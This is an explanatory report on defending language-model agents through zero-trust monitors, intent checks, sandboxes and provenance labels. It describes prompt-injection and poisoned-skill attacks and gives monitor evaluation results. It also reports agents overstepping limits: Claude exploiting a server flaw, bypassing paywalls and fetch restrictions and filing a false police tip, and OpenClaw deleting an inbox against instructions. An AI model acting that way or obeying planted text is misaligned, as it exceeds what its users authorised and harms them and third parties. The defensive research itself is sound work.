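# Zero-trust execution, intent verification and reasoning–action correlation for securing language-model agents

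## The security problem and the three designs

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step. People use agents to sort email, book travel, write software and pay bills. To do this, an agent needs its user's permissions, such as access to their mailbox, files or bank account. It also has to read text that strangers can write, such as incoming mail, web pages and shared documents. A stranger who gets the agent to obey that text can in effect use the user's permissions. Agents also exceed the limits their operators set when they cannot finish a task within them, even if no stranger is involved.

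Three designs are meant to keep an agent's actions within what its user authorised. Zero-trust execution trusts no content, component or earlier approval by default, and requires authorisation for every action. Intent verification checks each action against the user's request before the action runs. Reasoning–action correlation compares the purpose stated in the agent's reasoning with what the agent then does, and intervenes if they don't match. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined the three in one architecture, and the names used here follow that paper.

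### Agents, tool calls and the single stream of text

A language model only produces text, and an ordinary program around it turns that text into action. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with specific arguments, such as an email function with a recipient, subject and body. The program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends it back to the model, which picks the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another call. Because the model can act only through this program, other software can inspect each call and refuse it before it runs.

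Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, trace the weakness in agents to the context window, the text that the model reads at each step. It contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and the tool results returned to the model. The model often can't reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are only material to work on. Developers label the parts by role and train models to give a user's words more weight than a web page's, but this only creates a tendency, which a well-written page can overcome.

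Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Engineers dealt with it by sending commands and data separately. Ying and colleagues point out that a language model has no such separation, because its instructions are themselves data.

The damage from a wrong tool call depends on what the tools can reach. OpenClaw, the agent that Ying and colleagues studied, can reach most of a person's digital life. The Austrian software engineer Peter Steinberger launched it as Clawdbot in late 2025, and it was briefly called Moltbot before becoming OpenClaw in January 2026. By late February, more than 200,000 GitHub users had starred it. OpenClaw is open-source and runs on the user's own machine. It takes messages from over twenty services, including Slack, WhatsApp and Telegram, controls its own web browser,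 runs system commands, reads and writes local files, and keeps a memory of past conversations. Third parties extend it with plugins called skills, which users download from the ClawHub marketplace.

Ying and colleagues found that, as of March 2026, OpenClaw ran directly on the host machine with the same disk access as its user and no rigorous sandbox (a sealed environment that limits what a program can touch). *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) differs slightly, reporting that sandboxing and signature checks on plugins exist but users can switch them off. Either way, a user could easily end up running the agent without these protections.

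### Injection, overeager actions and malicious tools

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in untrusted content so that an agent reading it will follow them. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that its user or operator did not write, including tool results. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the agent. In a typical indirect case from Ying and colleagues, a user asks the agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains hidden instructions to upload a local configuration file to the attacker's address, supposedly to verify that the information is accurate. The theft requires only the tools the agent already has for reading files and sending data to the web.

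An attack can continue to affect an agent after the session in which it occurs. Deng and colleagues planted an invented policy rule in OpenClaw's long-term memory, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions. A defence that checks only the current conversation for hostile text would not find the cause.

An overeager action is a step an agent takes to finish its task that goes beyond what the user authorised, with no attacker involved. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed several on 9 October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts them into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also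 used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and that the unpaid fee was for a state agency's database.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, the model was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performing them. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its form to say that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, who didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Nobody had attacked the model. Its instructions, read literally, may even have covered filling in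 the form, which is part of what makes such cases awkward. It is obvious to a person that the model shouldn't have sent the tip, but it is not clear that anyone had written a rule against it.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The cases show that this happens but not how often, because Anthropic published neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs that contained one, as Rijo notes. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It is changing its training to make the behaviour rarer. It also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such actions.

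In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted the entire inbox of an AI alignment director at Meta, who had told it not to delete any emails. Ying and colleagues attribute the loss to context compression, in which the software shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the model to read. In their account, compression removed her instruction along with the rest of the older text. A rule stored outside the conversation, in software that checks each deletion, would have survived. In a test by Deng and colleagues, OpenClaw was asked for a basic security diagnosis and went on to make unauthorised firewall changes and restart services until nobody could reach the machine, although each tool call looked justifiable given the one before.

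With malicious tools, the harm can sit inside the function that the agent calls. Ying and colleagues report that attackers uploaded poisoned skills to ClawHub. Some contained hidden instructions for the model, and others contained malware that enlisted users' devices in botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Deng and colleagues showed that a poisoned skill can silently replace a legitimate one, so that an innocent request returns whatever the attacker wants. They also cite an audit in which about 26% of community-contributed tools had security vulnerabilities. That figure includes careless code as well as hostile code, so it overstates the share of tools built to do harm.

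A defence that works for one of these problems may do nothing for another. A filter for hostile instructions won't catch an agent that oversteps on its own. A check on tool calls will pass a request to convert a document, even if the converter also steals passwords. Only limits on what the converter can read and where it can send data would stop the theft.

### Zero trust, and the confused deputy

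The phrase "zero trust" comes from network security. Companies used to defend a network at its edge, with a firewall to keep outsiders out, while machines on the inside trusted one another. The research firm Forrester often quoted an old industry saying that compared the ideal network to an M&M, with a hard shell and a "soft chewy center". In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010), then an analyst at Forrester, proposed that defenders instead assume all traffic to be untrusted, wherever it comes from. ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) recalls that the report opened with the story of Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker who used access from his job to steal credit reports. A firewall does not stop someone who already has a password. Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* gives the concept's slogan as "Never trust, always verify" and dates the concept to 2009, a year before Kindervag's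 report.

Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) trace the idea of zero trust, which predates the term, to two sources. These are the US Defense Department's plans for a "black core" network, which secured individual transactions, and the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against trusting machines on the basis of their network location. Their document, *Zero Trust Architecture*, is Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the American government's reference text on the subject. *Zero Trust Architecture* advises organisations to assume that an attacker is already inside, give access only to those who need it, and authenticate and authorise each access request. In NIST's design, a policy decision point determines whether the rules allow a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out that decision.

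In principle, an agent fits this scheme without changes, since Rose and colleagues count applications and other non-human entities among the "subjects" that ask for access. But checking identity and permissions does not show whether an agent is still working for its user. After an agent reads a hostile email and begins to obey it, it is still the user's own agent and still has the user's permission to read the mailbox and make payments. The system has to check whose purpose the request serves.

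Applying zero trust to agents raises two problems. Authorisation at the start of a session is too coarse, because an agent that starts out harmless may later open a hostile message, so each tool call has to be checked, along with its arguments. It is also hard to limit "access only to those who need it". A payroll clerk needs much the same access from month to month, but an agent may need the bank account for one request and not for the next, so the system has to work out the right permissions from each request.

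A confused deputy is a program with valid permissions that someone without those permissions manages to misuse. Norm Hardy introduced the term in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one user who had no permission to write to the billing file gave its name. The operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

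Every component did what its designers intended, and no permission was forged. The compiler used its own authority to serve the user's request. Deng and colleagues apply the term "confused deputy" to agents that act on a hostile page or file. An agent is more exposed than the compiler in one respect, because anyone who can put a sentence in front of it can try to give it orders, whereas Hardy's user had to find a particular field that accepted a file name.

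### FASA, a blueprint that joins the three designs

The March 2026 paper by Ying and colleagues, most of whom work at Beihang University in Beijing, proposes a Full-Lifecycle Agent Security Architecture, or FASA. Its four layers follow an action from the text that prompts it to the resulting system activity.

The first layer, perception and isolation, handles incoming material. It strips executable content from web pages and documents and extracts their text. It audits the descriptions and code of new skills before installation. It also runs every tool in a short-lived container with restricted network access and only the privileges the tool needs. The container looks like the strongest of these measures. Stripping executable content does little against an injection written in ordinary English, because text extraction leaves it intact.

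FASA places intent verification in its second layer, decision and control. One component checks whether the agent's current actions fit predefined limits on its role, so it would flag a calendar assistant that tries to open system configuration files. Another checks the whole plan, because steps that are harmless on their own can combine into a theft, as when an agent reads a private key, compresses it and posts it to a website. A third inspects messages between agents. The role check is looser than the phrase "intent verification" suggests, because it compares an action only with what this kind of agent does. An assistant whose job includes payments stays within its role even when it pays the wrong person.

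The third layer, execution and response, is designed on the assumption that the earlier layers will sometimes fail. It includes reasoning–action correlation, which would intervene if, for example, an agent reasoned about summarising a file while the system opened a network connection. Monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system, tracks file access, new processes and network traffic, and can kill a process or isolate a container. The fourth layer, governance and evolution, feeds logs, outside reports of new threats and the results of simulated attacks back into the other three. Zero trust is the principle behind all four layers, and the containers apply it most concretely.

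FASA is a blueprint that Ying and colleagues call theoretical. They published it without measuring how many attacks it stops, how much legitimate work it blocks or how much time it adds. As of March 2026, they had early prototypes of ClawGuard, an implementation for OpenClaw. Engineers have used some of FASA's parts, such as containers and kernel monitoring, for years, but someone still has to define its "semantic consistency mechanism", including what it compares and how large a mismatch it tolerates. FASA is useful for showing where each design would fit, but the evidence for any of them has to come from other work.

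### The plumber's invoice

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Pay the plumber's invoice in Friday's email." The agent searches the mailbox, opens the message, reads the amount and the account number, and calls the payment tool with both.

In the easy case, the email contains the invoice and an extra line telling the agent to forward all the user's files to an outside address. If the agent obeys, anyone who compared the user's request with the resulting tool call would notice that they are unrelated.

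In the hard case, the email contains only an invoice. The amount is right, and nothing in the text is addressed to the agent. But the account number belongs to an attacker, who has forged the message or broken into the plumber's mailbox. The agent calls the payment tool to pay the plumber the sum on the invoice, exactly as the user asked. Because the user pointed to the email without giving an account number, the agent has to take the number from there.

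In the hard case, the email gives a false account number for the plumber but contains no planted instruction, so it isn't prompt injection by a strict definition. Accounts clerks lose money to the same trick. Catching it requires a second source for the account number, such as an earlier payment, a saved payee or a phone call, and neither the request nor the email provides one.

### Measuring a defence

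Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In the hard case, this means that money reaches the attacker's account. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that a check lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate actions it blocks. Task completion, which many papers call utility, is the share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes. Delay is the time the defence adds. A defence that asks the user to approve actions also interrupts the user.

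None of these figures means much alone. An agent that refuses to pay any invoice has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The attack success rate also differs from the check's false-negative rate, because an attack succeeds only if the model obeys the injected instruction and the check misses the resulting action. If the model obeys 30% of injected instructions and the check misses 10% of the resulting actions, about 3% of attacks succeed. The 10% no longer applies in an adaptive attack, which someone designs or tunes against the particular defence, because the attacker looks for actions that the check misses.

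Even a small false-positive rate adds up over a long task. If a check wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate tool calls, and its errors are independent, the chance that a task of *n* calls includes at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 40% for fifty calls. Harmful calls are also rare in ordinary use. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, the same check raises about a hundred false alarms for every real one, and reviewers will soon expect alarms to be false.

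Many published defences report their results on AgentDojo, a test suite that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. Xu and Chen cite it as evidence that indirect injection works in realistic tasks with several steps. AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; travel booking; and banking. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing each goal with every task in the same setting yields 629 test cases. In each case, the suite inserts the attacker's text into something the agent will read while doing the user's task, such as an email or a file. Program code, rather than a second model, then checks the final state of the simulated environment to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

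The runs measure task completion with no attack, task completion under attack, and attack success rate. Researchers can add new attacks to the suite, including adaptive ones, but results against its stock attack texts are weak evidence of how a defence would handle adaptive attacks. One banking task, in which the agent must pay a bill stored in a text file, is similar to the plumber's invoice. However, the attacker's goals are separate from the user's tasks. In the banking setting, an attacker may want an additional payment to his own account and request it in text planted in the bill. That is easier to defend against than a forged invoice, so a defence could stop all 629 attacks and still pay a forged invoice.

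## Zero-trust execution: enforcing limits outside the model

Zero-trust execution requires authorisation for every action. Its central part is a reference monitor, a small program outside the model that every action must pass through and that the model cannot alter. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes one such monitor for agents that work on machine maintenance, and calls a deterministic policy outside the model "the dominant defense pattern".

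The reference monitor goes back to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, warned that a single hostile user could modify the operating system and so bypass or suspend its security controls. The resulting remedy was to gather an operating system's security decisions into one small component that must check every access, resist tampering and be simple enough for people to verify. When this design is applied to agents, the model takes the place of the hostile user.

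*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally defines a monitor as a starting state μ₀ and two functions. The function decide(μ, *t*, *a*) takes the current state μ, a tool *t* and its arguments *a*, and returns a response and a new state. The function next(μ, ℓ) updates the state after the agent takes a step ℓ. Because it has a state, a monitor can change what it allows during a task. In the paper's "capability monitor", the state is the set of tools that the agent may currently use. Trusted input, such as a request from the user, can add tools to the set, and reading untrusted content removes a fixed list of them. For example, an agent might lose its email tool as soon as it opens a web page. According to *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), such a limit must be in place before the first untrusted read, because the attacker may be choosing the tool calls from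 then on.

### Untrusted content, untrusted models and untrusted tools

Rose and colleagues describe zero trust as a set of guiding principles rather than a single architecture. People who apply the term to agents use it to make three different claims.

One claim is that content is untrusted because any email or web page may be hostile. A developer who accepts only this claim can mark or filter incoming text and still rely on the model to follow the user's instructions. Spotlighting, for example, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions.

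A stronger assumption is that the model itself can't be trusted, so its next tool call may be wrong whatever it has read. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, assume that an attacker can trick the model. They treat the operator's written instructions as "soft constraints" and put the real limits outside the model. This approach also covers overeager actions, because a rule against a payment applies whether an attacker or the model's own persistence led to the attempt.

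Distrust can also extend to tools and other agents. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a client that authenticates to an agent platform, which then calls another tool or agent, so the client relies on something it never checked. The useful protection here is a limit on what the tool can access.

Designers often accept one of these claims without the others. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) allows for the possibility that the model obeys every attack, but assumes that the tools work as described, so its monitors would not detect a poisoned document converter. OpenClaw's design placed even more trust in extensions. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) found that the framework gave the text of an installed skill the same standing as the operator's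 instructions.

### The argument for a check outside the model

The case for a check outside the model starts from the claim that models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. If this is true, anyone who writes content that a model reads may be able to steer it. The resulting harm comes through the model's actions, so a check that the model cannot influence limits the harm however badly the model behaves.

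The opening claim, about instructions and data, depends partly on the model. Aljumaily and colleagues cite tests in which models separated the two poorly, but newer models resist injection far better than older ones did. A narrower version of the claim doesn't depend on the model's skill. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) considers an agent that finds a record in its memory that supposedly carries someone's authority. Neither the model nor a careful human assistant could verify that authority from the text alone. Verification requires something outside the text, such as a cryptographic signature.

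The step from there to "may be able to steer it" is safe only because the claim is weak, since it would hold even for a model that obeyed one injection in a million. For an agent that only tidies a photo album, such a small risk might not justify a monitor that sometimes blocks legitimate work. The monitor is easier to justify for a payment agent, because an attacker can keep sending emails until one succeeds.

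The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that harm comes through actions, because a misleading answer can do harm without any tool call. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor placed where an agent's machine exchanges data with the outside, but leaves harm from the agent's reply text out of scope. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a case of such harm, in which a skill posing as a finance tool got the agent to tell users that they had to install another program first. The program was malware, and users ran it themselves, so OpenClaw's command checks did not apply. A developer could also send replies through the monitor, but while fixed rules can detect a card number in a reply, they can't generally detect a false statement.

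An outside check limits the harm an agent can do if every action passes through the check, nothing the agent does can change it, and its rules include the limit that matters. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing such rules, states that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. Even if all three conditions hold, the agent can still do the worst thing that the rules permit. *Kairos* adds that authorisation often depends on an intent that nobody can specify in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or block an action must err towards refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through.

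In the experiments in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, an external monitor rejected all 750 records that were forged, tampered with, replayed or unsigned. In 1,350 trials, it never let the agent delete a file outside the scope of its token, a digital pass listing what the holder may do. But in 31 of 42 confused-deputy trials, the agent deleted files that the token did cover. The paper calls the perfect scores a correctness result, since deterministic checks must produce them if the code is right. The 31 deletions are more informative because they show that an attack can succeed within the limits the monitor enforces.

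### One payment, step by step

Suppose the plumber sends a genuine invoice for £180 as a PDF, and the agent writes a short script to extract the text.

Saboo and Dong run their agent's code in a sandbox under gVisor, software that handles a program's requests to the operating system so that the program never deals with the machine's real kernel. The sandbox has 64 megabytes of memory, a five-second time limit and no network connection, so if the PDF tricks the agent into writing a script that uploads the user's passwords, the script can't send them anywhere.

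The sandbox also keeps the agent from bypassing the monitor. An agent with an open network connection could contact a server directly instead of calling a tool. *Kairos* points out that a monitor placed where tools are called sees only the actions an agent declares, whereas one at the machine's boundary sees all traffic. However, a sandbox does not check what the agent does through permitted routes. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, ran four kinds of attack on agents in a computing cluster, and strict sandboxing alone caught two. The hijacked agents had valid credentials, and they could send data out through the encrypted connection to their language model because the cluster had to leave that connection open.

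Next, the agent needs permission to pay. The principle of least privilege is to give each component only the access its current task requires. Red Hat applies it with a standard procedure called token exchange. The agent platform holds a broad token from the user and presents it to an identity server, which checks it and issues a second token that works only for a named tool, covers fewer operations and expires sooner. The second token still records that the agent is acting for this user. Anyone who stole it would have little time and only one tool to misuse. Red Hat's post sets out the design and publishes code for it, but doesn't measure how well the design resists attack.

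The agent then proposes a call to pay £180 to the account number on the invoice. The monitor checks whether the payment tool is in the permitted set, whether the amount is under the limit and whether the task has already used its one payment. It can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to decide. For some actions, a system can postpone the decision. *Kairos*, for example, stages changes to files and other stored data in a separate area and can discard them later. Money sent to a stranger's account can't be discarded, so the monitor has to check a payment before it is made.

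An approved call may still fail, for instance if the bank's connection drops. *Agenra* counts an approved attempt against the quota even when nobody knows whether it went through. With a quota of one, the agent could not try again without new permission. This is inconvenient if the first payment failed, but it prevents the agent from paying the plumber twice.

Finally, the system writes the call, its arguments, the result and the time to an audit log. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes Aegis, a tool-call firewall that signs each log entry and adds a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that later changes can be detected. The log does not block calls, and it is of little use if the agent can edit it. Ge (2026) found in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* that OpenClaw kept its logs in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite them.

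Signatures have a similar limit. Saboo and Dong's agent signs every change it makes to a company's refund records, so an intruder who alters a record directly leaves an invalid signature. But if someone tricks the agent into approving the wrong refund, its signature on that change is still valid.

### Four monitors compared

Aljumaily and colleagues built a test environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools read sources such as email, files and web pages, and the other seven perform actions such as sending email or changing the settings of industrial equipment. A separate program evaluated each run by what had happened, without using any output from the defences.

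The four monitors are increasingly strict. The first checks only whether a tool is on a permitted list. The second also checks the arguments, but naively. The third, a hardened version, checks them after allowing for common disguises. The fourth, a task-bound monitor, permits only the calls that the particular task needs and restricts where confidential data can go.

The first experiment ran the monitors' code on 33 attack variants, without a model. Many variants disguise an argument. For example, an address ending in "evilcompany.com" would pass a naive rule that accepts any address ending in "company.com". The second experiment ran the 13 tasks with two open-weights models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 156 attack episodes for each combination of defence and model.

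| Monitor | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted-tool list | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With no defence, 66% of attacks succeeded against the smaller model and 86% against the larger. With the task-bound monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the monitor refused nearly all of those calls.

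Hardening the argument checks made no clear difference with the real models, although it cut the admitted variants from 18 to 6. The models mostly copied the attacker's call as written and did not try other disguises. Hardening matters against an attacker who keeps varying the arguments, and the authors only simulated that attacker.

All 14 attacks that got past the task-bound monitor belonged to one task. The user wanted a report on a pressure reading, and the attacker wanted the report to be false. The agent had permission to write the report, so the monitor had no basis for blocking it. The larger model followed this injection more often, which explains its higher rate of successful attacks. The monitor therefore limited which attacks could succeed, but their success rate still depended on the model's behaviour.

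There are good reasons not to read 1.3% and 7.7% as forecasts. The authors gave the task-bound monitor the same list of authorised actions that the judging program used, which they acknowledge partly explains its near-perfect score on most tasks. The experiment therefore tests how well enforcement works once someone has written the right policy, and writing that policy is the harder part. The attacks were fixed texts, and both models are small and date from 2024. The judging program also counted a report as falsified only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so it missed paraphrased lies.

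Spotlighting combined with a detector stopped every attack on the 7B model, while 7.7% succeeded against the task-bound monitor. The detector was the same model asked to spot attacks. On the 1.5B model, the combination let 10% of attacks through. Nobody had tuned the attacks to evade the detector, so tuned attacks may get through on the 7B model too.

The authors simulated the human reviewers and any attackers they did not run against real models. In the simulated worst case, where the model obeys every injection and tries every attack in the library, all the prompt-based defences failed completely. With the task-bound monitor, unauthorised effects occurred in 23.1% of episodes, but none was severe, and the average harm was 0.69 on a ten-point scale. These figures depend on the authors' severity ratings, which count a false report as minor, though an engineer who relied on the pressure reading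 might rate it differently.

In the simulation, average harm behind the task-bound monitor rose from 0.69 with every rule present to 1.62 with 80% of the rules and 3.21 with 60%. The exact numbers mean little outside this environment, but the trend suggests that an incomplete policy gives much weaker protection.

### Delay, blocked work and the labour of writing rules

Ge's Layered Governance Architecture (LGA) combines a sandbox, authorisation tokens and an append-only log, which add little delay, with a slower judge model that rules on each call. Measured separately, starting the sandbox took about 1 millisecond, checking the token less than 0.02 milliseconds and writing to the log about 4 milliseconds. In a test of the whole pipeline on 100 calls, these three layers together added about 18 milliseconds, with most of the increase due to slower log writes, while the judge took nearly a second.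 However, every block in that test came from the judge, so the test doesn't show that the other layers stop attacks. The prototype also used lighter isolation than the full containers Ge recommends for production.

Aegis is similarly fast. It extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments, checks it against 22 patterns of known attacks and then applies the operator's policies. Yuan and colleagues report that it blocked all 48 attacks in their test suite and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It also blocked 6 of 500 legitimate calls, or 1.2%. All six were ordinary database queries containing the word "OR", which also appears in a common attack, so these errors would mostly affect agents that often write such queries.

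The 48 out of 48 result is weak evidence of security because the authors assembled the suite from known techniques and expect that the patterns may miss new ones. Aegis is also not a full reference monitor, because it modifies the software library an agent uses to call its tools and misses calls made any other way.

Blocking a call can sometimes help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks on tool arguments and database contents can raise the share of tasks that an agent completes, because they stop it from silently corrupting records that it needs later. Aljumaily and colleagues saw a similar effect with the 1.5B model. Without any defence, it made unauthorised calls of its own in 40% of harmless runs and completed half of its tasks. The task-bound monitor stopped those calls, and completion rose to 71%. The 7B model made no such mistakes, and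 its completion stayed at 99%. A monitor may therefore help an error-prone agent more than a competent one.

Writing the rules is probably the larger burden. With *Agenra*, developers have to define what each tool does, which sources are trusted, where the system may look up facts and who can give approval. Li and colleagues say the guarantee is only as strong as these rules. They let a language model draft the rules from a task description, or start from a template, but still want a person to review them where the stakes are high.

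Rules are also easy to write badly. One rule in Saboo and Dong's demonstration is meant to stop refunds above the value of a $149 order, but it only checks whether the database command contains the text "149.00". A command could set a much larger refund and still pass by mentioning 149.00 somewhere else. This is only a demonstration, and Saboo and Dong sensibly recommend testing security rules automatically whenever the software changes. But a test finds only the mistakes its author thought of, and that is harder for a personal assistant that can run any command on a laptop than for a refund desk with a handful of actions to cover.

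### OpenClaw without a single enforcement point

Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, researchers filed 470 security advisories (notices of a flaw) against OpenClaw. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted them by the part of the system affected. The gateway, which passes messages between OpenClaw's components, accounted for 121, the connections to messaging services for 119, and the component that decides which commands may run for 77.

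The common pattern was that trust checks were handled separately in each part of the program. OpenClaw had separate code for 15 messaging services, and each piece checked senders in its own way. Thirteen of the advisories describe the same mistake, in which the code recognised approved senders by a display name or username that people can change. Anyone who took an approved sender's name could give the agent orders. The authors argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all thirteen.

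The command checker decided whether a command was safe by reading its text, but the operating system could interpret the same text differently. Researchers found several unrelated ways to exploit the difference, and each needed its own fix. The sandbox depended on how the user had configured the underlying container software, and OpenClaw did not check the configuration for dangerous settings until after the advisories.

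Three of the flaws, each rated moderate or high on its own, together let an attacker without a login go from influencing one of the agent's tool calls to running commands on the user's computer. One of them let the attacker rewrite the list of approved commands, so the attacker could alter the check itself. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the combination worked because no single component had information about the whole path from the tool call to the command. Developers who fix such flaws one at a time may leave other combinations exploitable.

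This is good evidence that scattered checks fail, but weaker evidence that a central one would have succeeded. OpenClaw was extremely popular and attracted unusually many researchers, and there is no comparable agent with a single monitor. Centralisation is also risky. The gateway, the most central component, had the most serious flaws (7 critical and 47 high), and an attacker who controlled it could reach everything connected to it. A faulty reference monitor would create the same risk, which is why its designers want it small enough to verify.

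### The two invoices

In the easy case, the plumber's email also tells the agent to forward all the user's files to an outside address. Suppose the policy for this request lets the agent search the mailbox, read messages and make one payment. If the agent tries to forward the files, the monitor blocks the action because the task doesn't include a tool for sending email. If it tries to upload them with a script instead, the upload fails because the sandbox has no network connection. Neither limit depends on whether the model follows the planted instruction.

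The case becomes harder if the planted line asks for an extra payment to the attacker's account. The capability monitor can't prevent this by removing tools after an untrusted read, because the agent needs the payment tool after it reads the email. A limit of one payment blocks whichever payment comes second, which might be the plumber's.

The hard case is an email that contains only an invoice with the attacker's account number. Every layer approves the payment because the token covers payments, the amount is under the limit, and the monitor finds a properly formed call to a permitted tool. Aljumaily and colleagues list "legitimate arguments that originate in untrusted data" among the problems their approach does not address. A spending limit caps the loss, but an amount under the limit, such as a plumber's bill, can still be worth stealing.

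The problem is simpler for Saboo and Dong's refund agent because, when a customer demands $10,000 for a $149 order, the company's own records contain the correct limit. The user's bank could similarly keep a list of approved payees. If the list includes the plumber's real account number, the monitor can refuse the attacker's. *ConfGuard* applies the same idea to machinery, comparing each proposed value with a physical model of the machine rather than checking only where the value came from.

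A payee list also blocks the first legitimate payment to any new plumber until someone adds him. The list itself needs protection too. *Agenra* warns that a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the monitor follows its rule correctly. Without a list, the monitor could still refuse to pay any account number taken from an email, if each piece of data carried a label recording its origin. That rule would block the forged invoice, but it would also block every genuine invoice that arrives by email.

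## Tracking where data came from

A list of permitted tools controls which functions an agent may call, but an attacker can often get what he wants by changing the arguments of a permitted call, such as the account number taken from a forged invoice. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder example, in which an assistant has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant can commit to both of its calls, one to read the calendar and one to send the email, before it reads anything. Text planted in a calendar entry then can't add a third call, but it can still change the body of the email.

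Some attacks still succeed when an agent has only the tools its task needs. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested a defence that asks a model which tools a task needs and removes the rest before the agent starts. On AgentDojo, it cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. Ten of those 20 were in the banking setting, where an attacker can often use the same payment tool that the user's task requires.

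To catch a wrong argument, a monitor needs a record of where the argument came from. A provenance label records the origin of a piece of data and stays with the data as the agent copies, summarises or combines it. Information-flow control sets rules for where labelled data may go. Its standard mathematical form goes back to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning.

### Integrity and confidentiality labels

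An integrity label records who could have written a piece of data, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. The simplest scheme uses trusted or untrusted for integrity and public or secret for confidentiality. For example, a stranger's web page is untrusted and public, while the bank's record of the user's balance is trusted and secret.

When an agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label for both trust and secrecy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write this as ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where ℓ gives an item's label, z is anything derived from x and y, and ⊔ (the "join") gives the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Joining trusted with untrusted gives untrusted, and joining public with secret gives secret.

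Labels can also list the people who may read data or who could have edited it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another. Only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both, because the join of two lists of readers is their overlap. The join of two lists of writers includes everyone on either list, so if these lists named the people who could edit each document, all four could have influenced the summary.

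The same rule covers whatever a model writes. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used, so the cautious choice is to give its output the join of the labels on everything it read. One untrusted email in the conversation therefore makes all the model's later tool calls untrusted. This is safe but very crude, and much of the work on these systems tries to avoid it.

Kolluri and colleagues describe two policies that use labels to decide which calls an agent may make. A "trusted action" policy allows a call only if the agent chose it in a trusted context, and it can also require particular arguments to be trusted. This would stop a payment to an account number taken from a stranger's email. A "permitted flow" policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers. This limits the damage even after an attacker has taken control of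 the agent, because it can send a document only to people who were already allowed to read it.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

One way to keep a model's context trusted is to give untrusted text to a different model. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a planning model that takes the user's request and has the tools, and a reading model that processes emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reading model's answers in named variables, so the planning model can have a summary displayed without seeing its text.

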